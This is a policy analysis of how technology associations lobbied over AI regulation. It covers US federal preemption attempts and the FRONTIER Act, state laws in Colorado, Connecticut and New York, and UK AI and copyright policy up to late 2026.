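State officials led much of the opposition. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later asked for its removal. Child-safety groups feared it would block state laws on deepfakes and chatbots. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

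That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, on a five-year version with exemptions. After she withdrew and the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the provision. The vote shows that the moratorium could not pass, but not that 99 senators rejected the idea of a national standard.

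Industry tried again within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress after five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI-related laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). State Republicans gave similar warnings.

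Scalise gave up the preemption attempt in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat to the opening offer. Child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders agreed on little else, but they could all oppose a blanket ban with no federal alternative. In Transformer's view, the industry groups that backed the attempt had asked for too much and would have to concede more next time.

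Transformer's argument about tactics is persuasive, but its claim that almost everyone prefers federal AI regulation to state regulation is too strong. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties, "strongly opposes any effort to override state-level artificial intelligence laws", by order or by statute, according to S&P Global (2025). Even a better federal law would not satisfy the conference's members if it overrode state laws.

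### What the president could do alone

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the money left in the federal broadband programme for purposes other than building networks.

The order did not cancel any state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court that it breaches the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and the second argument is difficult when Congress has passed no general AI statute. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC made the same objection in July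 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act.

Pressure can work without a court ruling, however. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker one in May 2026, while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The state might have done so anyway. Even a series of such changes would not give associations the common national standard they say they want, because each would apply in only one state.

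The order also asked officials to draft legislation but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, which was already a concession to the groups that had helped defeat the moratorium. The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Schruers said the framework "underscores the urgency" of American leadership in AI, and added that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". CCIA evidently wanted federal rules to be light as well as uniform.

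TechNet also wanted to avoid both a jumble of state AI laws and federal legislation that could handicap smaller companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in January that this was its top priority. TechNet could achieve both aims only if Congress preempted state laws without requiring much of companies, and Congress had by then twice declined to do so. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) described how lobbyists who had concentrated on the White House for a year turned back to Congress after the framework came out.

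### Audits in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill preempting state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted her to act. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that risks from AI cross state lines.

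The draft was the first serious offer to impose federal duties on AI developers in exchange for preempting state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. A federally licensed independent organisation would check their compliance twice a year. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

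In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Laws on the use of AI would stand, so a state could still regulate how employers use AI to screen job applicants, but California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not clearly distinguish from preemption.

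The associations all welcomed the draft, but some much more warmly than others. NetChoice came closest to an endorsement, calling it "a great start" and praising the federal standard, but it objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets. TechNet said the draft should help Congress write national rules that avoid a patchwork, and promised only to take part in the discussions. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

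BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and asked for changes to its definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting rules. Its statement does not mention preemption, even though BSA had been asking Congress for preemption "with precision". The likely reason is that the draft would not have preempted the state laws that worry BSA's members, who mostly sell business software. Those laws concern the use of AI in hiring or lending. The draft would have given companies that train frontier models relief from state laws, but almost none to companies that sell recruitment software. NetChoice had a similar problem with the children's online safety laws it fights in court, but it still praised the draft.

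Safety and consumer advocates also objected to the bargain. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch called it a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". BSA's and TechNet's statements were hardly celebratory, but Branch was right about the states, since the draft would have stopped them from regulating model development whether or not the federal rules covered the same problem.

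The sponsors had little support from House leaders, who had not embraced the draft five days after its release, according to *US House AI proposal draws tepid congressional response* (Whitford, 2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. A bill strict enough to attract Democrats might therefore have lost the president's support.

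### The ITI Institute's trip to Austin

A week before the draft appeared, a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin, Texas, at the expense of the ITI Institute, a non-profit whose parent organisation is ITI. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that they spent three days on tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. The group included senior counsels for the House subcommittee that oversees AI; an aide to the majority whip, Tom Emmer; and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two Democrats who help lead their party's work on AI in the House.

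House rules generally allow an organisation that employs lobbyists to pay only for one-day trips. A separate non-profit that employs no lobbyists can pay for longer trips, which is probably why the institute was the sponsor. The institute's spending does not have to appear in ITI's lobbying reports, but the House publishes travel forms that give the itinerary. According to the agenda filed by The ITI Institute (2026), its leaders were to brief the aides on the shuttle bus from the airport.

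Industry groups routinely offer such trips. Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) found that watchdog organisations were typically missing from the agendas. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) reports that the Innovative Future Collective, whose members include many lobbyists for AI companies, had taken aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. A consumer group can ask a subcommittee's lawyer for a half-hour meeting in Washington, but the ITI Institute hosted several of these lawyers for three days and chose whom they met.

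Shaw wrote that the draft came out four days after the aides returned, but the institute's agenda shows the trip ending on 28 May, which makes the gap seven days. Either gap left little time to rewrite a 269-page bill that two offices had been negotiating for months. The trip was also being planned well before the draft came out. On a form dated 23 April and published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a senior counsel to the Energy and Commerce Committee wrote that the trip would inform his work on legislation.

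The main terms of the bargain were also already public by then. ARI was running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The text also differed from what Shaw says ITI and its members had lobbied for, since it contained compulsory audits and their requests had included voluntary safety standards. The strongest evidence against a direct effect is that Lieu and Foushee, whose offices were among those that sent aides, rejected the draft on the day it appeared. They said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

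The trip may still have had an effect later. Committee lawyers keep working on a bill long after its release, and an aide who has had dinner with a company's policy staff knows whom to call with a technical question. But any effect on the later text was not visible on preemption, where the sponsors' next version moved away from ITI's position.

### From a narrower ban to a floor

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which reworked the draft's provisions on frontier models after seven weeks of comments. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It defines "large" developers as those with revenues above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.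 The draft's only test was $500 million in revenue, so the new definition adds young labs with low sales and high AI spending, and excludes rich companies that have spent less on AI.

Large developers would need an independent audit every year. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed body to assess their risk controls continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day.

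| Text | State laws it would displace | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, checks twice a year, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, continuous assessment of the largest |
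| Trahan's update, 19 November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Bill text not yet published |

The associations had asked for changes to thresholds and audits, and both changed. This helped them a little, since a developer in the middle tier would face one audit a year instead of two checks. But the largest companies would face closer supervision than before, which NetChoice probably did not want when it complained of an aggressive regime. The sponsors took comments from all sides, so someone else may have prompted a change that an association wanted.

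The bill's text moved towards the critics' position on preemption. It barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but exempted general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, supported the bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill did not include CCIA.

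On 19 November Trahan replaced the clause with floor preemption. If the federal law required an audit once a year, it would override a state law requiring one every two years, but not a state law requiring one every six months. Democrats had won control of the House in that month's elections. Like the dates of the Austin trip, the timing alone doesn't prove a connection, but the election is an obvious possible reason for the change, because a party about to control the House committees has less need to trade away state laws for a hearing. Trahan's office called the measure "her updated" act in a release reproduced by Targeted News Service. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, and he may not accept a version that gives up most of it.

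### What a floor would be worth to the associations

H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it within weeks, the bill will lapse when the new Congress opens in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The associations will then have to decide whether to support a federal floor.

Schruers left the question open at a Washington panel on 1 December, saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the issue was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". A federal floor would harmonise only the minimum, so a developer operating nationally would still have to meet the strictest state's rules, and would have a new federal regulator as well. Butler argued on the same panel that this would matter less if Congress matched the strongest protections in any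 state, because states would then have little to add, and courts could resolve any direct contradictions as they do now.

His answer is better than it may sound to a company's lawyers, but it depends on states being satisfied, and they may not be. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who was the panel's third member, wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. He objected even to a three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". It is also hard to judge which of two laws is more protective. One state might require five companies to report incidents within a day, while the federal law required twenty companies to report them within 15 days. Companies and attorneys general could spend years in court over that comparison.

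Refusing a federal floor also has drawbacks for industry. The offers have become steadily worse for it since 2025, when Congress was considering preempting state AI laws for ten years without imposing any duties on companies. States keep legislating, and each bill requires another round of hearings and letters. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

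But the associations and their allies can probably block a floor for the next two years, just as state officials and consumer groups have blocked a ceiling, because any bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. There are also some signs that a deal may be possible. Schruers asked Congress to define first what an auditor would measure, perhaps with help from international standards bodies, which is a milder position than opposing compulsory audits altogether.

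ITI has the most to gain from a deal because its members include frontier labs, to which the FRONTIER Act would apply. Most of the start-ups in TechNet and the software firms in BSA will never train a model with 10^26 calculations, so a floor would put no new federal duties on them. They would still be subject to the state laws on hiring, lending and chatbots that they complain about, because every version of the bill since June has left those in force. Even the FRONTIER Act as introduced, with its stronger preemption, would not give these members a single rulebook.

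## How have associations fought AI laws in the US states?

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, so technology associations contest them one bill at a time. An association can try to stop a bill, delay its effective date, or narrow it so that it covers fewer companies or requires less of them. In Colorado, Connecticut and New York, the associations failed to stop a major AI law, but each law ended up narrower. Their influence on the narrowing is hard to measure, because all three governors had their own reasons for wanting milder rules.

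### How many AI laws have the states passed?

Nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 considered AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release on CCIA's annual survey. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York were among the most active, and Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of some large AI developers. The release gives no totals, but *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, which represents start-ups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

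CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) also gives roughly 100, spread over 38 states. The totals differ because each tracker uses its own definition of an AI law, which may or may not include a ban on deepfake pornography, a study committee or a rule on how state agencies use chatbots.

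The number of bills depends even more on the definition. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 1,200 in 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only 210 that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' AI, less than a fifth of CCIA's 1,134. CCIA's total is a fair measure of how much its staff must read, but it exaggerates the patchwork of rules that a software company might have to follow.

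### From tracking a bill to suing over it

TechNet (2024) told Colorado legislators that it had worked on 761 bills in 45 states that year and tracked another 2,240. Of these 3,001 bills, 465 dealt with AI. Associations follow so many because, as CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, legislators often borrow from other states, so a definition passed in one state may soon appear in others. CCIA divides the work by region, with one manager for the Northeast and another for the West.

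Once a committee schedules a hearing, an association sends written testimony and often a speaker. It may also propose new wording, which is probably its most useful service to legislators with few staff. Joint letters show that the objections extend beyond technology companies. The American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) had 16 signatories, including ACT, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and TechNet as well as groups for hospitals, advertisers, lenders and payment companies.

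If a bill passes, an association can ask the governor to veto it. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) did so a month before California's governor vetoed that AI safety bill. If the bill becomes law, the association can sue. NetChoice has won permanent injunctions in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio against age checks and similar rules for online services, but not against general AI laws. The suit against Colorado's AI Act was brought by xAI, a company rather than an association.

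### Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 205 of 2024 was the first US law to place broad duties on both the companies that develop high-risk AI and those that use it. It aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies had to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems and explain decisions to the people affected.

Chamber of Progress (2024) testified against the bill in April. On 7 May the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto, and Chamber of Progress did the same three days later. Polis signed the bill on 17 May but expressed reservations. A week later the 16 groups wrote to him, agreeing with his reservations and asking for a task force that would let them help revise the law before it took effect in 2026.

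Within a month of Polis signing the bill, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised changes to it in a letter (State of Colorado, 2024). They proposed narrowing the definition of high-risk AI, replacing disclosure in advance with enforcement after the fact, and moving duties from small firms that use AI software to the developers who make it. TechNet supported a narrower definition, was open to the change in enforcement and thought a delay "prudent". It called the consumer's right to appeal "untenable in its current form". It still had "questions" about moving duties to developers, some of whom are its members.

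Legislators failed to revise the law in the regular session of 2025 and tried again in a special session that August. More than 100 organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios analysis cited in Simon's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Consumer advocates, unions and part of the business world were close to a deal one Sunday night, but it collapsed the next morning, mainly over how far developers and deployers should be liable when AI discriminates. Rodriguez said "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (The Colorado Sun (2025)). BSA's policy director said the deal "fell short" (Alamosa Citizen, *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*). Legislators then only moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Two days later, CCIA (2025) asked Polis to sign the postponement.

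Simon argued that the delay was not a victory for the industry, because every duty in the law survived. That was true in August, but the delay later helped the industry by keeping the law from taking effect while opponents prepared a replacement and federal pressure grew.

In October 2025 Polis appointed a working group that included technology companies, other businesses, unions, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools. It met in private, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Senate Bill 189 passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

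SB 189 mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and to give them a chance to appeal. It no longer requires risk-management programmes. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). TechNet thus got narrower duties and a start 11 months later than the original date, but consumers kept the right to appeal. Developers can still be liable, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the law voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools.

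Colorado's business groups had the most direct role in the final text of SB 189. The director of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce sat on the working group, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) describes the Colorado Technology Association as central to the negotiations. A coalition of unions and consumer groups also welcomed the bill as a first step, so industry did not simply dictate it. Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who voted for it, said it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted consumers to be able to sue.

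Polis had wanted a weaker law since the day he signed the first one. He also vetoed other bills to regulate the tech industry in 2026 (Axios, *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry*, 2026). On 27 April, a court order stopped Colorado from enforcing the old law (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The order came about six weeks after the working group's proposal, so it may explain why legislators hurried but not what they passed. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws came before the proposal and may have affected it. The FTC has said that narrowing the law was not enough, according to the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

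### Connecticut

Connecticut's broad AI bills of 2024 and 2025 both failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2024 he said "you shouldn't have one state doing it", an argument similar to the associations' own. In 2026 Senator James Maroney, who wrote the bills, proposed Senate Bill 5, which replaced the general framework for high-risk AI with separate rules on chatbots, hiring software, AI-generated content and whistleblowers.

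At the committee hearing on 4 March, CCIA (2026) asked legislators to pause the bill. It went through the text phrase by phrase and also argued, as it had to the White House in 2016, that existing laws covered most of the risks. On the same day CCIA (2026) asked only for amendments to a companion bill on privacy, so it does not oppose every bill outright. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), which summarises the testimony, also lists NetChoice and Chamber of Progress as opponents. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) wanted narrower definitions, later dates and exemptions for small firms. Several unions wanted workers to be able to sue and AI to become a compulsory subject of collective bargaining.

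The enacted law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes it, deals with several of CCIA's complaints.

| CCIA's complaint | Bill at the March hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI companion" could include ordinary customer service bots | Open-ended definition, in CCIA's view | Excludes most narrow, task-specific tools |
| Users will ignore constant reminders that they are talking to AI | At least hourly for everyone | Hourly for minors, every three hours for adults |
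| Rules on marking AI-generated content are unclear | Content must be "marked and detectable" | Embedded data on a file's origin, from tools with over 1 million monthly users |
| Operators will have to check users' ages | No clear way to show that a user is an adult | Still a problem, and social media feeds now need age checks too |

The match is good on the first three, but legislators could also have taken these changes from other states. Washington and Georgia use the same reminder intervals, and the rules on marking content began in California. CBIA claims credit in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) for protecting trade secrets and for keeping private lawsuits out of the rules on hiring software. A business group has an interest in telling its members that it achieved something, but several House Republicans said legislators had addressed their worries about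 small businesses, and the unions did not get the right to sue over hiring software.

The veto requests had almost no chance. Lamont and Maroney had already made a deal that put the governor's own proposals on children's use of social media and chatbots into SB 5, according to CT Mirror (2026). A veto would have blocked those proposals too. When the House passed the bill by 131 votes to 17 on 1 May, Lamont's spokesperson said the governor planned to sign it. On 6 May, NetChoice (2026) asked him to veto it, and CCIA did the same on 7 May. Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026).

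NetChoice's letter may also have been meant to prepare for a lawsuit. Much of it argues that the law violates the First Amendment, and it warns that Connecticut would face "the same litigation risk" as states NetChoice has already beaten in court. Its strongest arguments concern the social media rules, which require a health warning that covers three-quarters of the screen. Those rules do not take effect until January 2028, which leaves ample time to sue. A court could strike them down and leave the rules on chatbots and hiring in place.

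### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The bill would have required them to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The AI Alliance told legislators that the bill was unworkable. That November, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it, CCIA (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules in a report that highlighted New York. AI safety groups urged her to sign the bill as it was.

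Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on condition that the legislature amend it, a common practice in New York, and the legislature did so in early 2026. The amended law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out young labs that spend heavily but sell little. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027. Most of the new wording follows California's SB 53.

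The associations benefited from this, but the evidence that they caused it is weaker than in Colorado, where business groups sat on the body that wrote the replacement. Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's, and she signed about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Large AI companies could also lobby her directly.

The associations have since turned to New York City as well. On 5 October 2026, CCIA published the *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*, from a coalition led by the software association SIIA. The city matters to them because it already requires bias audits of some hiring software, a stricter rule than Connecticut's. A letter at the hearing stage has a better chance of changing a proposal than a veto request would.

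### Which tactics worked?

| State and bill | Stopped? | Delayed? | Narrowed? | Closest link between associations and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 205 | No | Yes, twice | Yes, heavily | Lobbying in August 2025, then seats in the working group |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | No, but earlier bills failed | No clear postponement | Yes, in part | Testimony on definitions, and CBIA's talks with legislators |
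| New York, RAISE Act | No | Start set for January 2027 | Yes | Public opposition while the governor was deciding |

A veto request seems to work only when the governor already dislikes the bill, as Lamont did in 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to tell whether the association persuaded the governor or just agreed with him. A delay is easier to get, because a sponsor can accept it without giving up any part of the law. It also gives a court, Congress or the next legislature time to change the rules before they take effect. Narrowing a law depends more on detailed work with legislators and officials, and local business groups often have better access to them than national associations do.

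The associations have found children's safety laws much harder to resist, because warnings about innovation carry less weight when both parties are responding to reports of teenagers' suicides. Fourteen states under single-party control, eight Republican and six Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025.

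Engine found that broad laws like Colorado's original act lost ground in 2026 as legislators turned to narrower rules for particular products and uses. The associations had opposed the broad laws, but the narrow ones are also a problem because each state chooses its own subjects, definitions and deadlines. A start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen different sets of rules.

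## What have associations changed in the United Kingdom?

Britain has no general AI law, so its technology associations have had little legislation to delay or narrow. techUK backed the government's decision in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators, and no government since has replaced that system. techUK has so far failed to get copyright law changed. Its opponents on copyright included trade associations for publishers, musicians and newspapers.

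### Five principles and no new regulator

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a White Paper setting out its AI policy for consultation. It proposed five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields without new legal powers. For example, the financial regulator would still oversee a bank's lending software, and the medicines regulator would still oversee a diagnostic tool.

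A year earlier, techUK (2022) had asked for a "proportionate, innovation-friendly and effective AI governance regime". In *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), techUK said the White Paper's approach reflected its recommendations, and the government quoted techUK in its press release. But techUK had based its 2022 paper on the National AI Strategy of 2021, in which the government had already promised a regime that "supports scientists, researchers and entrepreneurs". The association was largely encouraging ministers to do what they had announced, so the similarity is poor evidence that it changed their minds.

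The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a general employers' body, wanted an even lighter regime. The government had suggested that it might later require regulators by law to take account of the principles. The CBI's response to the White Paper, *AI regulation*, opposed that duty, compulsory standards and any general rule that companies must tell people when they use AI. It drew on techUK's views and endorsed techUK's more detailed answers on legal responsibility for AI, so officials heard some of the same arguments from both groups.

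Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have more say over data, told the government that regulators had too little money and too few legal powers. techUK agreed that they had too little money. Its witness told a committee that there were more than 95 regulators, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. In February 2024 the government offered them £10 million, about £100,000 each if shared equally.

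That offer came with the government's response to the consultation, which had drawn more than 400 submissions. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country". But they would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers had proved inadequate and they were confident that new rules would reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation. The government was still trying to understand the risks, so it was unlikely to meet the last condition soon. In *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI*, techUK welcomed the response and asked ministers to get the money to regulators quickly.

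### The bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That month's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but named no AI bill, as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* pointed out. According to press reports described in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and give more independence to the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The bill would have placed no new duties on most of techUK's members, who do not develop the most powerful models.

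Newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. By that summer, ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which tied AI safety to a much more bitter dispute. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, again contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

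*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee of MPs and peers also thought that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. That is a difficult subject for techUK because it has members on both sides of such contracts.

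Two months later a committee of MPs, starting from concerns about security and growth, reached a similar conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the law on the most capable models. For instance, the government has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt one. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

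Ministers neither ruled out a bill nor committed to one. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. That month the Foreign Office told the House of Lords that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", essentially the 2023 policy.

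On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Asked about a domestic AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The summit is not until November 2027, and the government has set no timetable for a bill.

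Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave another reason in a BBC interview on 6 December, arguing that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The EU is a partial test of this fear. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties there since August 2025, and the main American labs still sell to Europeans. But Britain is a much smaller market, so a company could leave it at less cost.

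These postponements suited techUK, but they are weak evidence of its influence. Concern about Washington could explain the 2025 delay, and concern about access to models the 2026 one. Only a lab can withhold its own model, so if Reynolds' worry is sincere, a few American companies have the leverage, not an association of mostly small firms. techUK probably mattered more in 2022 and 2023, when its support helped ministers present the White Paper as a plan that industry wanted.

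### A copyright exception with few friends

Training an AI model usually involves copying large numbers of books, articles, images and recordings. Lawyers call the automated analysis of such material text and data mining. As DLA Piper (2026) explains, British law has allowed it without the copyright owner's permission since 2014, but only for non-commercial purposes and where the user has lawful access to the work. A company training a commercial model in Britain therefore generally needs a licence for any protected material it copies.

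The government had already planned to allow data mining for any purpose, which Pinsent Masons (2022), a law firm, called a "very significant" change for AI developers. Ministers dropped the plan the next year after protests from the creative industries. They then tried to get the two sides to agree on a voluntary code, but that effort had also failed by February 2024.

Labour's consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception from which copyright owners could opt out. The government preferred the last option, which resembled the EU's rule. AI developers could have copied a newspaper's articles, for example, if they had lawful access to them and the newspaper had not stated that they could not use them.

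The main technology associations wanted more than that. techUK (2025) and OpenUK (2025), which represents the open technology industry, both preferred the broad exception with no opt-out. OpenUK pointed to more permissive rules in Singapore and the United States. techUK commended ministers for tackling the subject and accused rights holders of mischaracterising the proposals. It also warned that, without a compromise, AI development would move to countries with clearer rules. The warning was meant to hurry the government, but it also implied that techUK's largest members could manage without the exception.

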